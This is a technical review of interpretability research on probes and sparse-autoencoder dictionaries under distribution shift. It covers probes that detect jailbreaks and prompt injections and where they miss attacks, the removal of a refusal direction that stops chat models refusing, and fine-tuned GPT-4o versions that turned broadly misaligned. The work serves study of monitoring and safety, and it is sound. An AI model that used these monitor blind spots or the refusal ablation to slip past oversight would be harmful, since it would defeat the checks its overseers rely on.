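| Held-out domain or language | The property to detect | Whole subject area or language |

A dataset of true and false statements might include "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". A random split can put one in the fitting data and the other in the test data, so a probe may score better because it was fitted on a statement about Paris. Splitting by entity puts every statement about Paris on the same side. Splitting by template does the same for every sentence of the form "X is in Y", so the probe is tested on new wording.

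Holding out a dataset changes many small things at once, including the website the text came from, its typical length and how it was labelled. This makes the test realistic but harder to interpret. When Fomin held out a dataset of malicious prompts in several languages, the probe caught only 55.8% of them, but the language and the dataset had both changed, so the low score can't be attributed to language alone.

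Fomin also compared the last two designs on probes that detect malicious prompts, first leaving single datasets out of training and then whole categories, such as openly harmful requests. Average accuracy was 2.6 points lower when the whole category was left out, and for harmful requests it fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. That category has only two datasets, and the model represents them similarly, so training on one had helped the probe classify the other. A larger change usually makes the test harder, but not for every dataset. Accuracy on one dataset of attacks hidden in emails rose by 9.9 points when the rest of its category was left out too.

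### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out each dataset in turn, fits a new probe on all the others, and tests it on the one held out. Fomin adapted the method from earlier machine-learning research to test probes for malicious prompts. These prompts include jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model is processing, such as an email. His benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which he merged for this test.

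On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. These may be slightly too small, because he chose each model's layer for this comparison by accuracy on the left-out datasets.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so for these he could compare accuracy on fresh examples from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was new:

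| Dataset | Held-out test | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The held-out scores did not predict which datasets would have the largest drops. Mosscap and SafeGuard differ by less than two points in the first column and by 17 in the second. The small drop on Deepset is weak evidence because its test set has 116 examples, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 12.6 points.

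David and colleagues repeated the design with 29 datasets and 168,440 examples, comparing five kinds of probe. Accuracy was above 99% in ordinary cross-validation but between 77.5% and 82.1% on datasets left out of training. The leave-one-dataset-out test used clean text, although the paper is mainly about typing errors. These hardly change how a model understands a message, but they can shift its activations enough for a probe to miss a malicious prompt.

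Accuracy varied widely around these averages. The linear probe was right on more than 90% of examples in 15 datasets and on fewer than half in five. Its accuracy ranged from 0.4% on APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, to 100% on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of such tools. Only 7 of the 29 datasets contain both harmless and malicious prompts. On the others, a probe can score 100% by giving every prompt the same answer, so the results need to be read together. The probe flagged almost every conversation in APIGen-MT as malicious, so it may have scored 100% on InjecAgent by reacting to tool use rather than to the attacks.

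All these accuracies use a fixed threshold of 0.5, the midpoint of the probe's output. David and colleagues chose it because it requires no information from the left-out dataset. They argue that tuning the threshold for each dataset would test the probe together with a calibrator, while the test is meant to measure how a probe performs when someone deploys it without data to tune on.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but pooling scores across left-out datasets can distort it. The pooled figure compares malicious prompts from one dataset with harmless ones from another, although different probes scored them, perhaps on different scales. One of the five probes, a small neural network, had an average AUROC of 0.844 within the seven mixed datasets but only 0.747 when David and colleagues pooled the scores. Fomin's 0.912 is also a pooled figure, so part of his gap may come from mismatched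 scales rather than poor rankings within each dataset. His accuracy figures show that the gap is real, but its exact size in AUROC points is uncertain.

Pooling also makes the results look far more precise than they are. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC, while accuracy on individual datasets ranges from 42.8% to 99.6%. David and colleagues report 77.5% accuracy for the linear probe, weighted by number of examples. The margin of error would be 0.2 points if all 168,440 examples were treated as independent. Treating the 29 datasets as the sample instead gives an average of 76.9% and a margin of about 11 points. This margin is also rough, because the accuracies are very unevenly distributed and the 29 probes share most of their training data.

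David and colleagues do not report the unweighted average because the datasets range from 25 to 15,000 examples and the smallest ones are noisy. The concern is fair, but the standard error for 25 examples is at most 10 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 29 points across datasets. For predicting performance on a new dataset, the unweighted average and the full list of scores are more useful than the weighted average.

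The score on a left-out dataset also depends on which datasets remain for training. Both studies tested linear probes on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B and left out HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and OpenOrca, a set of ordinary instructions. Their accuracies on HarmBench were nearly the same, 42.8% and 43.0%. On OpenOrca, Fomin's probe was right on 98.0% of examples, while David and colleagues' probe was right on 60.9%. This gap is probably due in part to the different mix of remaining datasets, though the studies also fitted their probes somewhat differently.

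Each left-out score therefore measures one probe, fitted on one collection of datasets. The probe someone would deploy is fitted on all 29 datasets, so it has no left-out score. The average score describes how well probes built this way tend to transfer, if future data differ from these datasets about as much as the datasets differ from one another. Fomin warns that if the datasets were made in similar ways, the test will understate how much performance drops in real use.

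## Why can a dictionary fitted on one distribution misdescribe another?

A frozen dictionary can misdescribe the model on new data by rebuilding activations from directions other than the ones that matter there. This differs from how a probe fails, which is by making wrong predictions; a dictionary makes none. Lim and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation in May 2026, in which new data can rotate the part of the activation space that the model uses most, while a frozen dictionary stays aligned with the old part.

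### The faithfulness gap

The second-moment matrix M is the average of h hᵀ over the activation vectors h in a dataset. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀMu is the average squared size of the activations along u. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular, and their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the average squared sizes along them. Lim and colleagues define the active subspace as the space spanned by the top r eigenvectors, where the researcher chooses r.

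They summarise the dictionary in a similar way, using what they call the explainer subspace. This is the span of the top r left singular vectors of W, which are the r directions along which its columns are largest overall.

A projector is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside a subspace and removes the rest. Let P_S and P_T be the projectors onto the active subspaces of the source and the target, and P_D the projector onto the explainer subspace. The **faithfulness gap** is

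Δ = ‖P_T − P_D‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 when the two subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are perpendicular.

The first of two propositions limits how far the active subspace can rotate:

‖P_T − P_S‖ ≤ (2/γ_S) ‖M_T − M_S‖.

The last factor measures how much the second-moment matrix changed. γ_S is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues of the source matrix, and the proposition requires it to be positive. If those two eigenvalues are almost equal, a slight change in the data can swap which direction counts as active, so the bound becomes very loose.

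The second proposition limits the cost of a gap. Let L(P) be the average squared length of the part of a target activation that P removes. Then

(γ_T/2) Δ² ≤ L(P_D) − L(P_T) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ².

All the eigenvalues here come from the target matrix, and γ_T is the target counterpart of γ_S. L(P_T) is the lowest loss possible with an r-dimensional subspace, so the middle expression is the extra loss due to misalignment. The proposition assumes that P_D also keeps exactly r dimensions, and its lower bound is informative only when γ_T is positive.

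A two-dimensional example illustrates the propositions. Suppose the source eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and the dictionary keeps only the top eigenvector, (1, 0). It removes the second entry of each activation, which has an average square of 1, so the loss is 1. Now suppose the target distribution is the source distribution rotated by 30 degrees. The best single direction becomes (0.87, 0.5), which would again give a loss of 1, but the frozen direction gives a loss of 4 × sin² 30° + 1 × cos² 30° = 1.75.

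The gap is √2 × sin 30°, or 0.71. Both eigenvalue differences in the second proposition are 3, so both bounds equal 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is exactly the extra loss. The first proposition is less precise. The two matrices differ by 2.12, so the first proposition limits the gap to (2/3) × 2.12 = 1.41. This is twice the true value and the largest possible value for r = 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

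The loss can also rise without any rotation. If the target activations pointed in the same directions as before but were √2 times as long, M would double and the loss would rise from 1 to 2. The gap would be zero, so realigning the dictionary would not help.

### Do real dictionaries become misaligned?

Lim and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy network with 128 inputs, 256 hidden activations and 8 outputs. They fitted an SAE to its activations on random inputs, then gradually rotated and stretched the input distribution while keeping its total variance constant. The gap and the frozen SAE's reconstruction error both grew with the shift. This shows that the mechanism can occur, but not how much real text rotates, because the inputs were designed to do so.

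They then fitted a transcoder and an SAE to one layer of each of two small open language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. The source was a large collection of general text, OpenWebText for GPT-2 and the Pile for Pythia. The targets were the later web pages and financial filings described earlier, and HaluEval, the set of hallucination-inducing prompts.

The first proposition compares the two active subspaces, so it applies to the dictionary only if the explainer subspace matches the source's active subspace. The table shows how closely these two subspaces match for r = 64, with the measured distances converted to overlaps, where 100% means identical subspaces and 0% means perpendicular ones.

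| Overlap of the dictionary with the active subspace | Source | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% |
| Pythia transcoder | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-2 SAE | 26% | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| Pythia SAE | 23% | 19% | 4% | 5% |

The transcoder results fit the theory. Later web text barely changes the overlap for GPT-2, but the filings and hallucination prompts greatly reduce it in both models.

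The SAEs fit less well, because their overlap is low even on the source. A random 64-dimensional subspace would overlap by about 8% in GPT-2 and 3% in Pythia, so on the harder targets the SAEs' overlap is about what chance would give. However, this summary leaves out most of the dictionary. GPT-2's SAE has 24,576 directions for 768-dimensional activations, so it can use many directions outside its top 64. The gap is therefore a rough guide to what an SAE can reconstruct.

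### Measuring faithfulness on the target

A large gap matters in practice if it makes explanations less faithful. Lim and colleagues measure faithfulness in three ways, two of which use logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities.

**nComp** (normalised comprehensiveness) tests whether the latents that appear important really affect the output. The researchers replace the activation at the last token of a prompt with the dictionary's reconstruction and record the logit of the target token. They then remove the top 32 latents and record it again, and finally remove all the latents. The score is

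nComp = (ℓ_full − ℓ_without top 32) / |ℓ_full − ℓ_empty|.

If the three logits are 10, 5 and 4, nComp is 5/6, or 0.83. The score can exceed 1 if the remaining latents push the logit below its level with no latents. For example, if removing the top 32 latents lowered the logit to 3 instead of 5, the score would be 7/6.

**nAOPC** (normalised area over the perturbation curve) averages the same ratio over eight versions of the test, which remove the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 latents, so it depends less on the arbitrary choice of 32.

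The **cross-entropy change** is how much the model's next-token error rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, as in the earlier transcoder example. The error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Lim and colleagues report the absolute value of the change, so lower is better.

They treat higher nComp as better, but it isn't obvious that 1.6 is more faithful than 1.0. The score also starts from the dictionary's reconstruction rather than the model's original output, so a dictionary that reconstructs activations badly could still get a high nComp if a few latents dominate its reconstruction. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the cross-entropy change.

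The main results compare methods only on target data, but an appendix gives held-out scores for the unadapted dictionaries. The table lists these scores next to the transcoders' target scores. "Realigned" refers to the repair that Lim and colleagues propose.

| nComp of transcoder | Unadapted, source | Unadapted, target | Retrained, target | Realigned, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, later web text | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.118 | 1.494 |
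| GPT-2, financial filings | 1.011 | 1.025 | 1.034 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2, hallucination prompts | 1.011 | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.963 |
| Pythia, later web text | 0.746 | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.821 | 1.652 |
| Pythia, hallucination prompts | 0.746 | 1.021 | 1.393 | 1.693 |

Only one of the six unadapted target scores is below its source score. The nAOPC scores follow the same pattern. For the Pythia SAE, nComp was 1.438 on the source and between 1.425 and 1.690 on the targets, so it hardly fell either.

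The gap is also a poor predictor of where the drop occurs. For the GPT-2 transcoder, the filings and the hallucination prompts gave almost the same gap, but nComp stayed at its source level on the filings and fell by more than a quarter on the hallucination prompts. Some prompts may also be easier to score well on than others with any dictionary, so neither the drop nor the increases can be attributed to alignment alone.

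Retraining on target data raised nComp in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dictionary type and target. One of the two exceptions was the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, where the cross-entropy change also rose from 0.047 to 0.276. A transcoder trained on such prompts should reconstruct them better, so this training run probably went badly. Lim and colleagues suggest that retraining can distort useful structure from the original fit, and they do not treat the retrained dictionaries as an upper limit.

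### Realigning the dictionary

Their method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, changes the decoder and leaves the encoder alone, so every latent keeps its activation value. It has two steps:

1. Rotate the dictionary's r main directions onto the target's active subspace, using the rotation that changes the dictionary least.
2. Refit the decoder directions and the offset b so that the unchanged activation values rebuild the target activations as well as possible. Penalties discourage directions outside the active subspace and large departures from the rotated dictionary.

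The refit uses about 2,000 unlabelled target activations and takes half a second for GPT-2, compared with about 39 minutes for retraining on 100 million tokens. The realigned dictionary had a higher nComp than the unadapted dictionary in all 12 combinations, and a higher nComp than the retrained dictionary in 11. Its score is not a frozen result, even if one thinks a frozen test should allow such quick adaptation, because the refit used target data.

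The comparison also favours realignment somewhat. Lim and colleagues chose realignment's settings separately for each target, using nComp and the cross-entropy change on other prompts from that target, but kept the original settings for retraining. Realignment also raised nComp on source text, where there was no shift to correct, from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder. At least part of its benefit therefore seems to come from fitting the particular sample.

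The differences were much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the study. With a public SAE of 131,072 latents, realignment raised nComp on hallucination prompts from 0.789 to 0.794 and nAOPC from 0.572 to 0.597, and it reduced the cross-entropy change from 0.065 to 0.060. Without a source score, we can't tell whether the shift did little damage or realignment repaired little of it.

### Is alignment enough?

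If misalignment were the whole problem, removing the gap should restore faithfulness. Lim and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 transcoder with hallucination prompts by applying each step separately:

| Version | Faithfulness gap (r = 32) | nComp |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the gap completely made nComp much worse, while refitting without the rotation improved it and left most of the gap in place.

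The two-dimensional example suggests one reason. The frozen encoder still measures how far an activation extends along (1, 0). Replacing that direction in the decoder with the aligned one, (0.87, 0.5), reduces the average squared error from 1.75 to 1.32 rather than to 1, because the amounts are still measured along (1, 0). Refitting the decoder to those amounts gives the direction (1, 0.4) and an error of 1.23. The best decoder direction for the frozen encoder is therefore about 8 degrees away from the active direction.

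Once the rotation in this example exceeds about 70 degrees, aligning only the decoder gives a larger error than leaving it untouched. In the GPT-2 experiment, the gap of 7.63 out of a possible 8 corresponds to a typical angle of about 73 degrees. The 70-degree threshold depends on the example's made-up eigenvalues, so the closeness of the two angles is partly coincidence, but the real rotation was certainly large enough to make this problem plausible.

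Another possible reason is that the rotation step discards everything outside the dictionary's r main directions. With r = 32, the rotated decoder can only produce vectors in a 32-dimensional part of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. When Lim and colleagues applied the rotation to their GPT-2 SAEs with r = 512 and no refit, it raised nComp on all three targets, for example from 0.796 to 0.871 on later web text.

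Their case study illustrates what misdescription could look like. In a prompt where the model predicts "American", they estimated how strongly three transcoder latents pushed the model towards various words. They used direct logit attribution, which multiplies a latent's activation value by the match between its decoder direction and the model's output vector for a word. Under the frozen dictionary, the latents' combined attribution was 0.55 higher for unrelated words than for nationalities, but after realignment it was 1.39 higher for nationalities.

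But the researchers had picked those latents by their effect in the realigned dictionary. When they instead picked latents using the frozen dictionary and separate source data, the frozen version already favoured nationalities on unseen hallucination prompts by an average of 1.31, and realignment raised this only to 1.39. The results for first names and professions were similar, so the frozen dictionary seems to have described these concepts fairly well despite the large gap.

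Lim and colleagues have made the paper's claims more modest since the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. There, they wrote that the gap "controls OOD faithfulness degradation", where OOD means out of distribution, and that they prove their method improves on the unadapted dictionary. In the revised abstract, they claim only that the gap bounds the extra projection loss, the L(P) of the second proposition. They also replace the claim of a proven improvement with a bound on the extra projection loss that remains after realignment.

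The newer wording fits the mathematics better. The improvement theorem concerns the rotation step and projection loss, and assumes that the researcher knows the target's active subspace exactly. It does not imply that nComp will rise, and in the step-by-step test the rotation lowered nComp. The revised paper still concludes that geometry causes the loss of faithfulness, a stronger claim than the source scores support.

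### Longer contexts and unfamiliar activations

A dictionary can fail on the same kind of text it was fitted on if the passages are longer. Researchers often fit SAEs on short passages to save computing time, and it is easy to leave the passage length out of the list of components.

One public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small was fitted on 128-token passages from OpenWebText. On 1,024-token passages from the same source, these SAEs worked reasonably well near the beginning. Past 128 tokens, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents rose sharply, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions made its predictions much worse. SAEs for early layers were affected most, while some for later layers still worked fairly well at about 200 tokens.

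How GPT-2 represents position may explain part of this. The model learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector, so an SAE fitted on 128-token passages has had no training on the vectors for later positions. Before the first layer, an activation is only the sum of these two vectors, and the unfamiliar positions are the obvious cause. In later layers, the position vector is a small part of a much larger activation, so other causes probably matter too.

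Adding the same new vector to every activation can change the active subspace without rotating the original pattern. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the source activations average to zero and the target activations are the same points shifted by (0, 2). The mean squared activations along the two axes change from 4 and 1 to 4 and 5, so the second axis becomes the active direction and the gap rises to its maximum of 1.41.

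If a dictionary fitted on short web passages does badly on long financial filings, the cause could be the filings' vocabulary or their length. Cutting both datasets into passages of the original training length would separate these two causes.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that typos and jailbreak prompts also increase the number of active SAE latents in language models, and interprets many of these latents as spurious concepts that the model is really using. The increase could also occur because the frozen encoder needs more latents to approximate activations it was not fitted on. The count alone can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the sparse code z has changed, and realigning only the decoder does not affect that code.

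### Concepts missing from the source data

Some concepts are too rare in the source data for the dictionary to learn. SAE training minimises the average reconstruction error, and a direction that is useful on one token in a million reduces that average very little. The same concept may be common in specialised target data such as medical notes.

The faithfulness gap can miss this problem. Suppose a concept appears on 1% of target tokens, independently of everything else, and adds a vector of squared length 100 to the activation each time. On average, it contributes only 1 to the second-moment matrix along its direction. Other directions may have much larger eigenvalues, so the concept could fall outside the active subspace even though it matters a lot for the tokens where it appears.

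SAEBoost, the method in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), addresses missing concepts by keeping the original SAE and training a second one on the part of each target activation that the first fails to reconstruct. The combined reconstruction is x̂ + ê, where x̂ is the original SAE's reconstruction and ê is the second SAE's prediction of the error. To cover several domains, users can train one extra SAE for each and add all their outputs to x̂. The original latents don't change, so they can keep their written labels, but the combined tool needs a new test on a further distribution with all components frozen.

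In Lim and colleagues' experiments, SAEBoost raised nComp for transcoders on all six combinations of model and target. On the GPT-2 transcoder with hallucination prompts, nComp reached 0.921, close to the realigned score of 0.963. For SAEs, however, nComp was lower than with the unadapted dictionary in four of six combinations. Since the boosted SAEs often had a smaller cross-entropy change, the extra latents may have improved the reconstruction without making the top latents more important to the output.

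Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that ordinary training text may contain material the language model never learned to handle, and that SAEs fitted on such text may learn latents that don't reflect the model's normal computation. They therefore prompt the model with only a start-of-text marker, let it generate about 100 million tokens, and fit the SAE on those instead.

To test this, they trained pairs of SAEs with different random starting values and counted how many latents had a close match in the other SAE. For Pythia-2.8B, 29% matched when the SAEs were trained on self-generated text, compared with 13 to 22% for three sets of instructions, which were unfamiliar to the model because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The advantage was much weaker for Pythia-1.4B, where two of the instruction sets gave almost the same result as self-generated text.

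Self-generated text lost this advantage when compared with ordinary web text, giving fewer matching latents than the Pile in all five models tested and fewer than FineWeb, a large web collection, in four. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text already covers most of what these models have learned. Matching latents show only that training gives repeatable results, so two SAEs could match and still misdescribe the model on new data.

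Unlike realignment and SAEBoost, FaithfulSAE uses no target data, so its scores on a new target can still count as frozen results. Lim and colleagues found that it raised nComp in 8 of their 12 combinations, while giving more weight to unusual source examples during training raised it in 5. On the hallucination prompts, the ordinary GPT-2 transcoder scored 0.737, FaithfulSAE scored 0.740, and the reweighting method scored 0.732.

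## Does a frozen dictionary still work after the model is fine-tuned?

A dictionary fitted before fine-tuning usually reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations fairly well, but it can miss directions that matter for the new behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model, trained only to predict ordinary text, with a chat model, made by fine-tuning the base model to follow instructions. Researchers would like to use one dictionary for both because training dictionaries can take a lot of computing power. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of over 400 SAEs for Gemma 2. Training them took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

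Fine-tuning shifts the dictionary's input distribution even when the text stays the same, because it changes the model's activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the same web text through the base and chat versions of six models. In the middle layers, the activation vectors from the two versions had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on about 17% of tokens, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

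### Separating the model from the text

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) distinguish changes in the language model, the SAE's training data, and the task used to score the SAE. They trained SAEs on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B using web text, then scored them on the chat version using about 4,000 user conversations. For one middle-layer SAE, replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the next-token error by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model.

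He and colleagues warn that the lower figure does not necessarily mean the SAE suits the chat model better. They think the chat tasks are more robust to the errors an SAE introduces. They also had no SAE trained on the chat model for comparison, so it is unclear how close 0.090 is to the best possible result.

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They used the same documents as for the base model's SAEs but added chat formatting tokens, so the two sets of SAEs differed mainly in the model they were trained on. On answers written by the chat model, the base SAEs raised the next-token error almost as little as the chat SAEs did. However, the chat SAEs were not trained on real conversations, and SAEs trained on the chat model with such conversations might have done better.

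Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of model and text separately. They trained base SAEs on 2 billion tokens of web text and scored them by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). FVU is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation.

| Model | Scoring text | FVU of the base SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | Starting point |
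| Base | Conversations | About 5% higher |
| Chat | Conversations | A further 2–3% higher |

The new text therefore hurt the base SAEs' performance more than the new model did. SAEs trained on the chat model with conversations did about 9% better than the base SAEs, even though they had only a quarter as much training data, so the true gap may be larger. On the Qwen models, the base SAEs lost very little performance in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the many conversations in Qwen's original training data.

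Transfer also depends on how much fine-tuning changed the model. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found good transfer on Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but not on the first Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually much. Even where transfer worked, the SAEs failed on tokens with extremely large activations, such as the start-of-text token. These made up less than 1% of activations, but their errors spread to later computations, so much of the analysis excludes these tokens. Applying the SAE to every token would give worse results.

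*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports a large drop in overall performance on Gemma 2B. Some individual latents still seemed to behave similarly in the base and fine-tuned models, so a particular latent may transfer even when the average score is poor.

### What do reconstruction scores hide?

Next-token error can make transfer look better than FVU does. On web text, the base SAE raised the Mistral chat model's error by 0.10, while an SAE trained on the chat model raised it by 0.08. But the base SAE explained only 61% of the variance in the activations, while the chat SAE explained 69%. Lieberum and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly gives new weights to old features and also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base SAE that missed these new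 features would have a higher FVU but almost the same error, even if the features mattered a lot on a few tokens.

Refusal is a useful test because researchers already know a steering vector that controls it. They find this vector, called the refusal direction, by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Removing it from a chat model's activations largely stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

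In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared base SAEs from Gemma Scope with copies they trained further on chatbot conversations. The table gives the next-token error of the Gemma 2 2B chat model with each SAE in layer 15, where they found the refusal direction.

| Text | No SAE | Base SAE | SAE with chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
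| Web text | 2.859 | 2.987 | 2.934 |
| Harmful prompts | 5.646 | 5.365 | 5.625 |
| The model's own answers | 0.299 | 0.445 | 0.321 |

On web text, the two SAEs did about equally well. On harmful prompts, the error was lower with the base SAE than with the other SAE or no SAE, but this does not make the base SAE more faithful. Lieberum and colleagues had also seen SAEs lower the error on user prompts, and they explain that fine-tuning does not train a chat model to predict what users write. On the model's own answers, the base SAE raised the error by 0.146 and the other SAE raised it by 0.022.

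Yeo and colleagues also report a "recovered" score, which almost hides this difference:

recovered = (error with activations set to zero − error with SAE) / (error with activations set to zero − error without SAE).

Setting a whole layer's activations to zero damages the model so much that any reasonable SAE scores close to 1. For example, if zeroing the layer raised the error by 8, the two SAEs would score 0.98 and 1.00, the scores Yeo and colleagues report for this layer.

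The base SAE also reconstructed the refusal direction less accurately than the SAE with chat training, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 compared with 0.98. Squaring these gives 0.74 and 0.96, so about 26% of the squared length of the base SAE's reconstruction is perpendicular to the refusal direction, compared with 4% for the other SAE. Yeo and colleagues still considered the base SAEs good enough for finding refusal latents on prompts, and changing those latents altered how often the model complied with harmful requests.

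### Would the same dictionary have failed without fine-tuning?

Yeo and colleagues trained their second SAE on both a different model and different text, so either could explain its better reconstruction. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024) trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using the Pile for one and conversations for the other.

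The SAE trained on the Pile failed to rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable latents. Its most refusal-related latent was too broad and was less effective for steering than the direction itself. The SAE trained on conversations rebuilt the direction better and had more useful refusal latents. According to Galichin and colleagues, the same researchers found that an SAE trained on a base model can also approximate refusal directions if its training text consists of conversations.

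For refusal, the dictionary's training text seems to matter at least as much as the model it was trained on. If a dictionary does badly on a chat model, fine-tuning may not be the cause, since a dictionary trained on the chat model itself with web text can have the same problem. This evidence covers only refusal in small models, and other behaviours may depend more on the model.

### Does transfer depend on the layer?

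Frozen dictionaries seem to transfer worst at the layer closest to the output. When He and colleagues tested SAEs at all 32 layers of Llama, they found a significant drop on the chat model only at the last one. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

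The researchers compared SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream by inserting both kinds into the instruction-tuned model at six depths. At five depths, the two kinds changed the model's error by almost the same amount. At the deepest, layer 27, the base SAE did worse, especially on text that the model wrote in response to instructions. They suggest that the base model's activations at this layer lack some of the directions that matter for following instructions, which would fit the geometric account of Lim and colleagues.

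Galichin and colleagues went only about three-quarters of the way through each model, so their modest losses may not apply to the final layers.

### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues argue that dictionaries transfer because fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features. They use the term **feature drift** to mean that the features remain relevant, but the chat model activates them in different contexts or by different amounts.

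To test the idea, they looked at tokens where the base and chat vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Their SAEs allow 100 active latents per token. They divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in at least one, and the ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the model and layer, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of their 100 active latents.

The SAE's squared error on the chat vector was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base vectors. The dictionary therefore captured some of what had changed, but the remaining error could still contain new features. The overlap is also hard to interpret without a comparison on tokens whose vectors barely changed, because a small change can replace several of the top 100 latents if many have values near the cut-off.

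A case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B gives more direct evidence. For each model, the researchers picked the 64 latents whose average activation rose most on harmful requests, and only 5 latents were in both sets. They then combined the decoder directions of each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction:

| | Latents picked on base model | Latents picked on chat model |
|---|---|---|
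| Cosine similarity to refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the combination | About 70% | About 10% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | Under 5% | About 50% |

Base-SAE latents can therefore be important to refusal in the chat model. But a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction accounts for only 26% of that direction's squared length. The rest could be spread over other latents or missing from the dictionary, so the result doesn't rule out that fine-tuning added something new.

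Part of the drift may also come from the prompts. The chat model received its usual formatting tokens, while the base model received the request followed by a line break. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal latents are most active on the formatting tokens at the end of a prompt, and that omitting them greatly reduces the latents' activation. Running the chat model with the base model's format would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of fine-tuning.

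### What does drift do to thresholds and labels?

Fine-tuning can make a latent's frozen threshold wrong even if its decoder direction is still useful. The SAEs in Gemma Scope have a learned threshold for each latent and set any value below it to zero. If the threshold is 4 and fine-tuning lowers the latent's value on some token from 5 to 3.5, the SAE outputs 0, as if the feature had disappeared.

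Upward drift in a latent's value before thresholding causes false alarms. Suppose a latent always activates on a concept that appears on 1 in 1,000 tokens. On other tokens, its value before thresholding follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its threshold is 3. In a million tokens, it activates by mistake about 1,350 times. If fine-tuning raises the mean to 1, mistakes rise to about 22,700, and the share of activations that involve the concept falls from 43% to 4%.

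The latent's label would then be wrong for nearly all its activations. A researcher might not notice, because people usually write and check labels using the strongest activations, which could still involve the concept.

A label can also become incomplete when a latent gains a new role. One refusal latent that Yeo and colleagues found in Llama had the label "words and phrases related to safety and suitability in usage contexts". The label may describe the text that activates the latent, but it omits that the latent helps the chat model refuse requests, a role it could hardly have had before the model learned to refuse.

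Comparing each latent's activations on the same text in the original and fine-tuned models is a more informative test for drift than counting active latents, because the total can stay the same when some latents become more active and others less so. The comparison requires no labels.

Drift can also be a useful signal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that began giving malicious answers on many topics after fine-tuning on bad advice in a single field. They trained one SAE on text from GPT-4o's original training data and applied it unchanged to the model before and after fine-tuning. Then they ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much each one's average activation on 44 test prompts had risen.

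One of the top-ranked latents seemed to represent a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed them. The rise in its activation also separated the study's misaligned models from the aligned ones.

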